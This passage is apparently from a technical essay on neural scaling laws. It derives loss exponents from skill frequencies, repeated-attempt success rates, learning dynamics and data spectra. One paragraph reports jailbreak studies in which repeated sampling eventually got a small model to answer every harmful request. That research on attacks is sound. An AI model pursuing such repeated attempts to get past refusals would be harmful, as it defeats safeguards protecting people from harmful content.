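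If each of those 1,000 skills needs 100 examples, the network learns nearly all of them at about the same time. It has learned about 2% of them after 80,000 examples and 97% after 120,000, so the total loss also drops abruptly. The total loss therefore falls smoothly only if the skills have widely different frequencies.

Frequencies can also fall geometrically, with each skill half as common as the one before. Learning $n$ skills then leaves $2^{-n}$ of the excess loss, so the excess falls exponentially with model size, and a model with room for ten more skills has about 1/1,000 of the excess loss. But each further skill takes twice as much data to learn, so doubling the data adds one skill and halves the excess. This is a power law in the amount of data $D$, with an exponent of 1.

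Hutter shows that the error still falls at close to $1/D$ when skill frequencies fall off even more steeply, as long as there are infinitely many skills. He takes the much smaller exponents of real networks to suggest that real data is less concentrated than this. So a straight line on a log-log plot of error against data doesn't prove that the skill frequencies follow a power law. Plotting error against model size would help distinguish the two cases, because the curve would be exponential for geometric frequencies.

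If the list of skills is finite, the loss eventually stops following a power law, and it starts to deviate long before the network learns the last skill. When the network has learned $n$ of $K$ skills, the excess loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha} - K^{-\alpha}$. For α = 0.5, this is 10% below the power law when the network has learned 1% of the skills, and 50% below when it has learned 25%. For α = 0.1, it is already 63% below at 1% of the skills, where the local exponent is 0.27 instead of 0.1. A fit with a free floor could miss this deviation completely, by recovering the right α with a floor lower than any network can reach.

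As the lookup learner gets more data, its error eventually falls exponentially, once only the rarest skills remain. Hutter showed this with the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the distinct words occur only once. The learning curve for classifying these words was close to a power law at first and later fell faster.

| Skill frequencies | Excess loss as N grows | Excess loss as D grows |
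|---|---|---|
| Power law without end | $N^{-\alpha}$ | $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ |
| Power law over $K$ skills | Power law, then a steeper fall to zero | Power law, then exponential |
| $K$ equal skills | Straight line to zero | $e^{-D/K}$ |
| Geometric | Exponential | About $1/D$ |

The data column assumes that labels are correct and that one example is enough to learn a skill. With noisy labels and squared error, the error for a finite list of skills would eventually fall as $1/D$ instead of exponentially.

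### Repeated attempts at the same problem

The same mathematics applies when a trained model attempts each problem in a set $m$ times and succeeds if any attempt is correct. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found for mathematics problems that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in $m$. When most problems have been solved, this quantity is nearly equal to the share still unsolved. Hughes and colleagues also found a power law for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content it should refuse.

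Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this should be surprising. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance that all $m$ attempts fail is $(1-q)^m$, which falls exponentially with $m$. They checked this on existing data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and several chat models on 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, but for most models the average across problems followed a power law.

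The explanation lies in the problems with success rates near zero. Let the density of problems with success rate $q$ be about $B q^{\beta-1}$ when $q$ is small. For many attempts, $(1-q)^m$ is close to $e^{-mq}$, and the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^\infty B\,q^{\beta-1}e^{-mq}\,dq = B\,\Gamma(\beta)\,m^{-\beta}$$

Substituting $u = mq$ takes $m^{-\beta}$ outside the integral and leaves a constant, written with the gamma function $\Gamma$. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent $\beta$ requires a density of this form near zero.

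Two sets of problems can have the same average single-attempt success rate of 50% but improve differently with repeated attempts. If every problem has a 50% success rate, ten attempts leave 0.1% unsolved. If the rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $\beta = 1$ and the average failure rate after $m$ attempts is $1/(m+1)$. Ten attempts then leave 9% unsolved, and a hundred leave 1%. About 95% of the failures remaining after a hundred attempts come from problems with success rates below 3%.

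Hutter's result is a special case. If each skill counts in proportion to its frequency, the frequencies $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ put a weight proportional to $p^{-1/(\alpha+1)}$ on frequencies near $p$. This gives $\beta = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$, the same data exponent as before. The result in both cases depends on the weight on the slowest exponentials, which must follow a power law all the way down to a rate of zero for the total to follow one indefinitely.

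In the jailbreak experiments, the results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, had no such tail. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, and the average failure rate of the attacks fell faster than any power law.

The result also gives a way to forecast with fewer attempts. One can fit a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculate the curve of average success from it, instead of extending the curve directly. Problems with no observed successes still inform the fit, because one can estimate from their number how much of the distribution lies below the smallest rate the sample can measure. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit, which would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as many attempts to match its accuracy.

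Schaeffer and colleagues can only conjecture why the success rates have this distribution. One possible explanation is that test designers deliberately include a wide range of difficulty. Another is that researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern such as a power law. If either is right, a new set of problems may well behave differently.

### Where a heavy tail could come from

The skill models assume that skill frequencies follow a power law, but they don't explain why this should hold across unrelated kinds of data. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, proposes an explanation based on percolation theory, the study of how random links join points into clusters.

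He represents all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and links two neighbouring points if the same rule handles both. The format of an input, such as pixels or tokens, has no particular relation to its meaning, so he treats the links as random, each present with probability $p$. Each cluster of linked points is then a skill, because one rule handles all of its inputs, and the cluster's size determines how often the skill is needed in the data.

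The clusters are small when $p$ is low, and one giant cluster dominates when $p$ is high, so there is no longer a list of skills. At the threshold in between, clusters of all sizes exist. In six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size $s$ then falls as $s^{-5/2}$, and the chance that a random point belongs to a cluster of size $s$ or larger falls as $s^{-1/2}$. Brill takes a cluster's rank $k$ to be proportional to this chance, so its size is proportional to $k^{-2}$. This means α = 1, which gives a data exponent of 0.5 if the rule inside each cluster is easy to learn.

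The step from chance to rank is doubtful. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, and on the grid that number falls as $s^{-3/2}$, not $s^{-1/2}$. Sizes would then fall only as $k^{-2/3}$, so slowly that the frequencies on an endless list would add up to more than one, and the tail-sum derivation would not apply. Brill's simulations cannot settle this, because he grew each cluster from a starting point, which favours large clusters in the same way as his formula. They do support his account of learning once the sizes are given. In these tests he used a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts from the closest known example, and gave it each point's cluster label.

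Brill predicts a data exponent of 0.5, higher than the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.37. He suggests the gap means that language models could still learn more efficiently from data. It could equally mean that α is not 1, since the skill model gives an exponent of 0.37 when α is about 0.59.

Even if the ranking step can be repaired, the theory works only if $p$ is close to the threshold, and it does not itself explain why $p$ would be. Brill argues that $p$ is near the threshold because people choose data worth learning from. Far below the threshold almost nothing generalises, and far above it a single rule depends on too many input features to be learned efficiently. He also assumes that all clusters are equally complex and that training examples are a uniform random sample, and he leaves the search for such clusters in natural data to future work.

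## Calculating when each skill appears

In the tail-sum argument, we assumed that a network learns each skill all at once, after a time inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. In the multilinear model of Nam and colleagues, that timing follows from gradient descent, and there is a formula for the whole learning curve of every skill. We can also use the formula to work out when "all at once" is a fair description.

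### One product for each skill

Let $g_k(x)$ be the function that solves skill $k$. For the parity puzzles, it equals 1 or −1 on inputs that belong to puzzle $k$, and 0 on all other inputs. The model's output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k b_k\, g_k(x)$$

Training adjusts only the numbers $a_k$ and $b_k$, so N here is the number of skills the model can represent. The correct output on skill $k$ is $S g_k(x)$, where $S$ is a fixed scale. The product $R_k = a_k b_k$ is the skill strength, which is close to zero at the start of training and equals $S$ when the model has fully learned the skill.

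Every input belongs to exactly one skill, so the squared error splits into separate terms:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k\le N} p_k\,(S-R_k)^2 + \frac{S^2}{2}\sum_{k>N} p_k$$

No term contains the parameters of two different skills, so each pair $a_k, b_k$ changes as if the other skills did not exist. With plentiful data, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = \eta\, p_k\, b_k\,(S - a_k b_k), \qquad \frac{db_k}{dt} = \eta\, p_k\, a_k\,(S - a_k b_k)$$

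The speed of each parameter is proportional to the size of the other. While both are small, both barely move, but any growth in one speeds up the other. If they start equal they stay equal, and the rule for differentiating a product gives

$$\frac{dR_k}{dt} = 2\eta\, p_k\, R_k\,(S-R_k)$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards the limit of its food supply. Starting from a small strength $R_0$, the solution after $T$ steps is

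$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_0}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k S T}}$$

The strength grows exponentially at first, but it starts so low that the growth doesn't show on a plot. Then it rises visibly and slows as it approaches $S$.

### How abrupt the rise is

The skill reaches half its full strength when the second term in the denominator equals 1. It reaches 10% when that term is 9 and 90% when it is 1/9. Solving for $T$ gives the half-way time and the width of the rise from 10% to 90%:

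$$T_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(S/R_0-1)}{2\eta p_k S}, \qquad \Delta T = \frac{\ln 9}{\eta p_k S}$$

Both are proportional to $1/p_k$, as the tail sum requires. A skill that is a tenth as common takes ten times as long to appear, and its rise also lasts ten times as long. In their ratio, the frequency and the learning rate cancel:

$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_{1/2}} = \frac{2\ln 9}{\ln(S/R_0-1)}$$

So the abruptness depends only on how small the skill strength is at the start.

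| Starting strength $R_0/S$ | Half-way time, in units of $1/(2\eta p_k S)$ | Width, in the same units | Width as a share of half-way time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 96% |
| 1/10,000 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 48% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 32% |
| $10^{-12}$ | 27.6 | 4.4 | 16% |

A smaller starting value lengthens the plateau before the rise but doesn't change how long the rise takes. The rise looks abrupt only compared with the plateau.

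A single-layer model has no such plateau. If a single parameter $w_k$ that starts at zero replaces the product $a_k b_k$, gradient flow gives $w_k = S(1-e^{-\eta p_k T})$. This curve is steepest at the first step, and its width is always about 3.2 times its half-way time. When $S = 1$, the width is exactly the same number of steps as in the product model, so the second layer delays the rise without making it faster.

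Whether skills appear one at a time also depends on the starting strength. The half-way times of neighbouring skills differ by a factor of $((k+1)/k)^{\alpha+1}$, which shrinks towards 1 for rarer skills. With α = 0.6 and a starting strength of one millionth, each of the first four skills reaches 90% before the next one reaches 10%. From the fifth skill on, neighbouring rises overlap. For the first hundred skills to appear one at a time, the starting strength would have to be about $10^{-119}$. So in any list of skills long enough to produce a power law, most of the rises overlap.

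The power law holds despite this overlap because it requires only that progress on a skill depend on $p_k T$. The single-layer model also meets this condition, and Nam and colleagues show that it has the same scaling exponents. We therefore cannot infer from a smooth power law in the total loss whether individual skills rise abruptly.

### The linear networks of 2013

The S-shaped curve predates the scaling laws for language models. In 2013, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training of a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. In Nam and colleagues' restatement of the result, the singular value decomposition splits the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets into independent modes. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output and has a strength $\lambda_k$. If the input features are uncorrelated and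 equally variable, and the weights start small, each mode grows along the logistic curve above, with $\lambda_k$ in place of $p_k S$ in the exponent. This is why linear networks learn the strongest components of a task first.

Nam and colleagues replaced the input directions with skill functions and let frequency determine the order in which the model learns them. A drawback is that their multilinear model has its skills built in, whereas gradient descent finds the modes of a linear network by itself.

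The delay also depends on the two layers starting at similar sizes. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that $a_k^2 - b_k^2$ stays constant throughout training. If $a_k$ starts much larger than $b_k$, it hardly moves, and $b_k$ approaches its target as a single-layer parameter would, with no plateau. The initial weights can therefore determine whether a skill appears suddenly, even when the data and architecture are the same.

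### The exponents and their conditions

With N and D plentiful, every term of the loss is $p_k$ times some function $F$ of $p_k T$. Replacing the sum with an integral and substituting $k = u\,T^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ gives

$$L \propto T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)} \int_0^\infty u^{-(\alpha+1)}\,F\!\left(u^{-(\alpha+1)}\right)du$$

where $F$ absorbs the constants. The integral does not depend on $T$, so the exponent for training time is α/(α+1) whatever the exact shape of the learning curve. The exponent for data is the same for a different reason. With its skills built in, the model needs only one example to learn a skill, so its data law is the one Hutter derived for a lookup table. Nam and colleagues prove the laws under these conditions:

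| Bottleneck | Exponent | Value for α = 0.6 | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time T | α/(α+1) | 0.375 | $N^{\alpha+1} \gg T$, with D far above $T^3$ and $NT^2$ |
| Data D | α/(α+1) | 0.375 | $N^{\alpha+1} \gg D$, with T somewhat more than proportional to D |
| Model size N | α | 0.6 | $N^{\alpha+1} \ll T$, with D far above $T^3$ |
| Compute C = NT | α/(α+2) | 0.231 | $N^{\alpha+1} \approx T$, with D far above $T^3$ |

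In these conditions, T is the number of steps multiplied by $\eta S$. The time needed to learn the rarest skill the model has room for is proportional to $N^{\alpha+1}$. Training time is the bottleneck if training stops well before that point, and model size is the bottleneck if training continues well past it. The compute-optimal stopping point derived earlier lies between these two regimes. The conditions on D ensure that the skill frequencies in the training set are close to the true ones. The laws may hold with less data than the proofs require.

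Here too, the loss deviates from the formula when the number of skills is finite. In simulations with 50,000 skills and α = 0.1, the loss fell faster with training time than predicted.

The rule for compute also conflicts with measurements on language models. At the optimum, N grows as $C^{1/(\alpha+2)}$ and T as $C^{(\alpha+1)/(\alpha+2)}$. For α = 0.6, ten times the compute should go into 2.4 times as many parameters and 4.1 times as many steps. The two grow equally only as α approaches zero. With α = 0.34, from Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for model size, N should grow as $C^{0.43}$, which is below the exponents of 0.46 to 0.50 that they estimated.

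### Tests on a two-layer network and a transformer

Nam and colleagues tested the formulas on a two-layer network that learned five parity puzzles with α = 0.6. Each puzzle depended on three of 32 bits. They slowed the model's learning by the factor of 22 described earlier and set each skill to require 800 examples and four hidden units. They fitted all three numbers to a network trained on a single puzzle.

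They then used the three constants and the skill frequencies $p_k \propto k^{-1.6}$, which sum to one across the five skills, to predict when each skill appears. The first skill makes up 59.3% of the data, so it takes a training set of about 800/0.593, or 1,350, examples to include 800 of that skill. The fifth makes up 4.5%, so it takes about 17,700 examples to include 800 of it.

| Skill | Share of the data | Half-way time, relative to the first skill | Total examples needed | Hidden units needed |
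|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 1 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 3.0 | 4,090 | 8 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 5.8 | 7,830 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 13.1 | 17,700 | 20 |

The real network's skills emerged close to the predicted points on all three axes. This is a good result for a theory with one fitted number per axis, but the test favoured the theory because all five puzzles have three relevant bits and are equally hard. A constant measured on one puzzle should therefore apply to the others. If one skill took ten times as many examples as another of the same frequency, the formula would need a separate constant for it, and a forecaster could not measure that constant before the skill appeared.

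The network deviated from the predictions differently on each axis. On the time axis, each curve finished slowly because neurons that shared a skill learned it at different speeds. In a small network with three hidden neurons, each neuron's contribution followed its own S-shaped curve, and one took about twice as long as the other two.

On the data axis, the real transitions were sharper than predicted. If the training set contains $d_k$ examples of skill $k$, and $d_k$ is below 800, the published formula gives a strength of

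$$\frac{R_k}{S} = 1-\sqrt{1-\frac{d_k}{800}}$$

This reaches one half at 600 examples. The real network showed less progress than this when it had few examples of a skill. Nam and colleagues suspect that it treats a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise in the common ones. The gap may be larger than they report, because they obtained the formula by converting a loss into a strength with the relation $L_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(S-R_k)^2$. That relation holds only if the partly learned function is a scaled-down copy of the correct one, which it is not in this regime. Calculating the strength directly from their definitions gives $R_k/S = d_k/800$, which rises linearly and predicts even more early progress. Both versions reach full strength at 800 examples, so the totals in the table do not change.

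Results varied most with model size. With ten hidden units, the formula predicts full strength on the first two skills, half strength on the third and none on the others. The network learned the first skill in all ten training runs. In eight of them it also learned the second, and its strength on the third averaged 0.71. In one of the other two runs, it skipped the third skill and reached 0.78 on the fourth. In the other, it failed on the second but reached 0.88 on the third. A network with few spare neurons can miss a common skill and learn a rarer one, probably because of its random starting weights.

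The transformer test was narrower, covering only the spacing of skills in training time. Nam and colleagues trained a transformer on five puzzles with α = 0.9 and recorded when each skill passed 5% of full strength. These times grew as $k^{\alpha+1}$, as the model predicts, so the fifth skill takes about 21 times as long to appear as the first. They did not test whether the transformer follows the formulas for data and model size.

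In both tests, the theory assumed that learning one skill does not affect learning another, although nothing in a real network keeps the skills separate. Nam and colleagues conjecture that they stay separate in practice because their frequencies are spread out, so a network has mostly learned one skill before it makes progress on the next.

### Networks that have to find their skills

For a certain class of shallow networks, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that this separation occurs. The target in their problem is itself a two-layer network:

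$$f^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{P} s_k\,\sigma(v_k\cdot x)$$

Each skill is a direction $v_k$ in a $d$-dimensional space, with strength $s_k$. A second network is trained only on random inputs and the target's outputs. Its neurons start out pointing in random directions, and it must learn the $v_k$ through online training of both layers at once.

The search produces a plateau. Let $u$ be the squared cosine of the angle between a neuron and the direction it will eventually learn. For a typical random start in many dimensions, $u$ is around $1/d$. In the simplest case they treat, where $\sigma$ is a particular fourth-degree polynomial, gradient flow gives

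$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx 8 s_k u^2, \qquad u(t) \approx \frac{1}{1/u_0 - 8 s_k t}$$

as long as $u$ is small. The approximate formula blows up at $t = 1/(8 s_k u_0)$, which is about when the neuron locks on to its direction. Half-way to that time, $u$ has only doubled, and after 99% of the wait it has grown a hundredfold. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a hundredfold increase from $1/d$ still leaves $u$ below 0.05. This growth is faster than exponential, so the transition is even sharper than the one in the multilinear model. Ren and colleagues prove that, as the dimension grows, the transition occupies a vanishing share of the waiting time.

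They also prove that the skills barely interfere with one another. While the weights are tiny, neurons have almost no effect on each other. Once a neuron has learned a direction, that direction no longer contributes to the error, so it stops attracting other neurons. The order of learning depends on the strengths $s_k$ and on how well some neuron is aligned with each direction at the start, so a weaker skill can be learned earlier if a neuron happens to start well aligned with it.

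If $s_k^2$ falls as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the total loss follows a power law. The exponent for model size is still α, but the exponent for training time is different. In the multilinear model, skills differ in frequency, which affects a skill's learning speed and its share of the loss equally. Here skills differ in strength, and a skill's learning speed is proportional to $s_k$ while its share of the loss is proportional to $s_k^2$. Weak skills are therefore learned sooner relative to their share of the loss.

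| Resource | Skills differ in frequency (Nam and colleagues) | Skills differ in strength (Ren and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Training time T, fixed learning rate | α/(α+1), or 0.375 for α = 0.6 | 2α/(α+1), or 0.75 |
| Data D | α/(α+1), or 0.375 | α/(α+1), or 0.375 |
| Model size N | α, or 0.6 | α, or 0.6 |
| Compute C, fixed learning rate | α/(α+2), or 0.231 | 2α/(α+3), or 0.333 |

The last column gives two exponents for what looks like the same quantity, since online training uses fresh examples at every step. They differ because of the learning rate. Random batches add noise, so to learn a weak direction, the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to that direction's strength. The number of steps needed then grows as $1/s_k^2$ instead of $1/s_k$. The exponent of 0.75 describes the loss during a single run at a fixed learning rate, whereas 0.375 describes the final loss of separate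 runs, each with a learning rate suited to its length. Within this model, extrapolating from the curve of one run would greatly overestimate the improvement from longer runs.

Ren and colleagues simulated the problem with 1,024 directions in 2,048 dimensions, at strengths equivalent to α = 0.6. The lowest loss at each level of compute fell with roughly the predicted exponent of one third, though slightly faster because the number of directions was finite. The simulations used exact average gradients, so they did not test the effect of noisy batches.

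The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The inputs are Gaussian noise with no structure, the directions are all at right angles, and their number is small compared with a power of the dimension. The learning network uses the same function $\sigma$ as the target, and $\sigma$ has no linear or quadratic part, which would make the directions easier to learn. The theorem also assumes that the strengths follow a power law. So the proof covers skills that the network must find instead of built-in ones, but only if the skills are independent by construction.

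### Neural Quadratic Forms

Products of two parameters might seem to be a peculiarity of simple models. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, argue that they occur in nearly every kind of network layer at the start of training. A layer usually consists of interchangeable units, such as neurons, attention heads or convolution channels, and swapping two units leaves its output unchanged. Suppose also that the layer is a smooth function of its weights, and that the gradient for a unit is zero when all of that unit's own weights are zero. For small weights, the output is then approximately

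$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \sum_i w_i^{\top} A(x)\, w_i$$

Here $f_0(x)$ is the output when all the weights are zero, $w_i$ is the vector of weights of unit $i$, and the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input and the architecture. Every term after the first is a product of two weights, as in $a_k b_k$. In a two-layer network, the products pair each neuron's input weights with its output weight. In an attention layer, they pair the value weights with the output weights. The query and key weights, which determine what the layer attends to, enter only in products of four weights, so at first the layer averages over its inputs.

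In general, the features in this model compete or cooperate as they grow, and the equations have no explicit solution. If the data makes the features independent, each follows the same logistic curve as before and appears after a time proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the scale of the initial weights. Ziyin and colleagues allow a feature's growth rate and its share of the loss to fall at different rates. In the notation used here, if the share falls as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ and the growth rate as $k^{-\rho}$, then after training time T the network has learned the first $n \propto T^{1/\rho}$ features and the excess loss falls as

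$$n^{-\alpha} \propto T^{-\alpha/\rho}$$

Setting $\rho = \alpha+1$ gives the time exponent of the multilinear model, and setting $\rho = (\alpha+1)/2$ gives the one Ren and colleagues found. Predicting the exponent for training time therefore requires knowing both how often each skill occurs and how fast the network learns it.

In experiments with two-layer networks, convolutional layers and two kinds of attention layer, the approximation tracked training closely at an initial weight scale of 0.01 and visibly failed at 0.2. It also stayed accurate with three optimisers, including Adam, which the theory does not cover. The targets were quadratic forms, so the approximation could in principle represent everything the networks had to learn.

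The approximation leaves out some of the jumps the other two models describe. For a two-layer network, it is linear in the input, so it cannot compute parity. It also requires smooth activations, but the network in the parity tests used ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Ziyin and colleagues saw plateaus their model does not explain, which they attribute to products of three or more weights.

The theory also doesn't explain why growth rates and loss shares would follow power laws. Ziyin and colleagues tested the predicted exponents by giving a network cosine waves as ready-made features, with strengths that fell as a power law. The loss followed the predicted power law. When they gave a standard two-layer network the raw input instead, its loss didn't follow a power law.

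## Deriving exponents from the spectrum of a task

Many tasks have no obvious list of separate skills. For example, a network that predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's weather map improves mainly by using finer detail in the map. Its loss can still follow a power law, and linear regression is enough to show how. The calculation uses the task's spectrum instead of skill frequencies. The spectrum lists the strengths of the task's independent input directions in decreasing order.

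### Learning one direction at a time

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, but rotating the input axes gives uncorrelated features $\psi_k$, each of which measures the input along one direction. The strength $\lambda_k$ is the variance of feature $k$. In photographs, the strong directions are mostly broad patterns of light and dark, and the weak ones are fine detail. Suppose that the model's output and the target are both weighted sums of these features:

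$$f(x) = \sum_k w_k\,\psi_k(x), \qquad y(x) = \sum_k w_k^*\,\psi_k(x)$$

Because the features are uncorrelated, the squared error splits into one term per direction. If every $w_k$ starts at zero, gradient flow shrinks the error in each weight exponentially, and the loss after $T$ steps is

$$L(T) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \lambda_k (w_k^*)^2\, e^{-2\eta\lambda_k T}$$

Direction $k$ accounts for $\lambda_k (w_k^*)^2$ of the target's variance. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, assume that both this share and the strength follow power laws:

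$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-b}, \qquad \lambda_k (w_k^*)^2 \propto k^{-a}$$

The number $b$ describes how quickly the directions weaken, and $a$ describes how quickly their contribution to the target shrinks. The target's variance is finite only if $a > 1$.

With a learning rate of 1 and $\lambda_k = k^{-b}$, the model learns direction $k$ after about $1/\lambda_k = k^b$ steps. After $T$ steps it has learned roughly the first $n = T^{1/b}$ directions, and the loss comes from the others:

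$$L \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-a} \approx \frac{n^{-(a-1)}}{a-1} \propto T^{-(a-1)/b}$$

If the model instead has unlimited training but only the first N directions, then $n = N$ and the loss falls as $N^{-(a-1)}$. This exponent doesn't contain $b$, because with enough training the model learns even weak directions completely.

The table uses $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1.25$, which give exponents of 0.4 for training time and 0.5 for model size.

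| Steps T | Directions learned | Loss left, counting each direction as learned or not | Loss left, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 12.1% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 251 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 1,585 | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.77% | 0.51% |

The all-or-nothing count overstates the loss by about half in every row, so it gives the correct exponent but too large a constant. Ten times as many steps divide the loss by 2.5, while ten times as many directions would divide it by 3.2.

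Setting $a = b = \alpha+1$ gives exponents of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ for training time and $\alpha$ for model size, matching the skill model, where both power laws come from the skill frequencies. The general formula of Ziyin and colleagues, $T^{-\alpha/\rho}$, gives the same training-time exponent with $a = \alpha+1$ and $\rho = b$.

Linear regression gives the same exponents but different individual learning curves. Each direction follows the curve of the single-layer model, which has no plateau, so linear regression produces a power law without emergence.

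### The data-manifold argument

Geometry gives one reason to expect a power-law spectrum. In 2020, Sharma and Kaplan argued that a network's exponents depend on the intrinsic dimension $d$ of its data, the number of independent ways realistic inputs can vary. Realistic inputs form a $d$-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible inputs, and $d$ can be far smaller than the number of pixels or other raw inputs.

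Suppose a network divides this manifold into about $N$ regions and fits a simple function in each. Halving the width of every region takes $2^d$ times as many regions, so the width shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$. If the target is smooth and the network fits a linear approximation in each region, the error within a region is proportional to the square of its width. A squared-error loss is then proportional to the fourth power of the width, so it falls as $N^{-4/d}$.

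Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) give a matching argument for data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. The distance from a new input to its nearest training example shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, and a smooth model that fits its training examples exactly can make only small errors close to them. They prove that the loss falls at least as fast as $D^{-1/d}$ under mild smoothness conditions. They also estimate, but do not prove, that it typically falls faster, as $D^{-4/d}$.

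Halving the loss would take twice as much of the resource in 4 dimensions, 8 times as much in 12, and 1,024 times as much in 40.

To test this, Bahri and colleagues used one network, the teacher, to label random inputs and trained other networks to imitate it. They could set $d$ by changing the teacher's number of input features, and the measured exponents closely matched $4/d$. On standard image datasets, where they had to estimate $d$ from the data, the relationship was much less clear. Grouping the 100 classes of an image dataset into fewer, broader ones had no visible effect on the data exponent, but adding noise to the images of another dataset changed it. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. In spectral terms, regrouping changed the target but apparently left $a$ unchanged.

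The argument is hard to test for language models because $d$ is unknown. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 for model size implies $d \approx 12$, but Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 implies $d \approx 53$. Most of the difference between these exponents comes from whether the fit includes a loss floor, so a dimension inferred this way depends as much on the fit as on the text.

The manifold argument and the spectral one are closely related. A linear model's spectrum is also the spectrum of its kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two inputs by multiplying their features together and adding up the products. Suppose the inputs lie on a $d$-dimensional space that wraps around in every direction, so that the independent directions are waves. The number of waves with a frequency of at most $q$ grows as $q^d$, so the $k$-th wave has a frequency of about $k^{1/d}$. If the kernel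 has $t$ continuous derivatives, the strengths must fall at least as fast as $q^{-(d+t)}$, which means

$$\lambda_k \lesssim k^{-(1+t/d)}$$

High-dimensional data allows a flat spectrum because many waves have similar frequencies. If the strengths fall as slowly as this limit allows and the target has random weights of equal typical size, then $a = b = 1+t/d$ and the exponent for model size is $t/d$. A smoother kernel or a lower dimension makes the loss fall faster.

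### Limited features and limited examples

Real networks have no list of input directions from which to keep the strongest $N$, so *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) studies a random-feature model, which is a linear model trained on fixed random transformations of the input. In the paper, each example starts as $M$ hidden numbers $x_1, \dots, x_M$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variances $\lambda_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The label is a weighted sum of all $M$ numbers, and the random weights have the same typical size, so again $a = b = \alpha+1$.

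The model receives only N random mixtures of the hidden numbers:

$$\varphi_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} u_{jk}\,x_k, \qquad j = 1,\dots,N$$

The model fits the labels of D examples by linear regression on N mixtures of $M$ hidden numbers, with a penalty on large weights, where $M$ is much larger than N and D. The strongest hidden numbers dominate every mixture, so N mixtures give good information about roughly the N strongest and little about the rest.

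The number of examples limits the usable spectrum in the same way. The training features form a table with a row for each of the D examples and a column for each of the N features. This table has at most min(N, D) independent directions, so its spectrum has at most that many nonzero entries. With 1,000 features and a million examples, the model can use about 1,000 directions, and the other 999,000 examples mainly help it estimate the weights on those directions. The limit is also about 1,000 directions with a million features and 1,000 examples.

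The simulated loss closely followed a simple formula when Maloney and colleagues chose the best penalty for each N and D:

$$L(N,D) = L_0\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If N stays fixed while D grows, the loss levels off at $L_0 N^{-\alpha}$. This plateau is the contribution of the directions that N mixtures cannot resolve, so more data cannot remove it. The lowest loss for a given total of N and D comes from increasing them equally. For $\alpha = 0.5$, $L_0 = 1$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the formula gives a plateau of 0.0316:

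| Examples D | Loss | Gap above the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.073 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.0332 | 0.0015 |
| 100,000 | 0.0318 | 0.00016 |

At the top of the table, ten times as much data reduces the loss by a factor of 3.0, close to the 3.2 that an exponent of 0.5 implies. At the bottom, the loss barely changes, but the gap between the loss and its plateau shrinks by a factor of 9.8, close to the 10 that an exponent of 1 implies.

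Bahri and colleagues had identified these two kinds of scaling a year earlier. In the resolution-limited regime, the growing resource is the bottleneck and determines how fine a detail the model can represent, so the exponent depends on the data. In the variance-limited regime, the other resource is the bottleneck, and the growing resource only averages out random variation around the plateau, which gives an exponent of 1 for nearly any task.

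| What grows | What stays fixed | Regime | What follows the power law | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | N, much larger than D | Resolution-limited | Excess loss | Depends on the data |
| N | D, much larger than N | Resolution-limited | Excess loss | Depends on the data |
| D | N, much smaller than D | Variance-limited | Gap above the plateau | 1 |
| Width | D, much smaller than the width | Variance-limited | Gap above the plateau | 1 |

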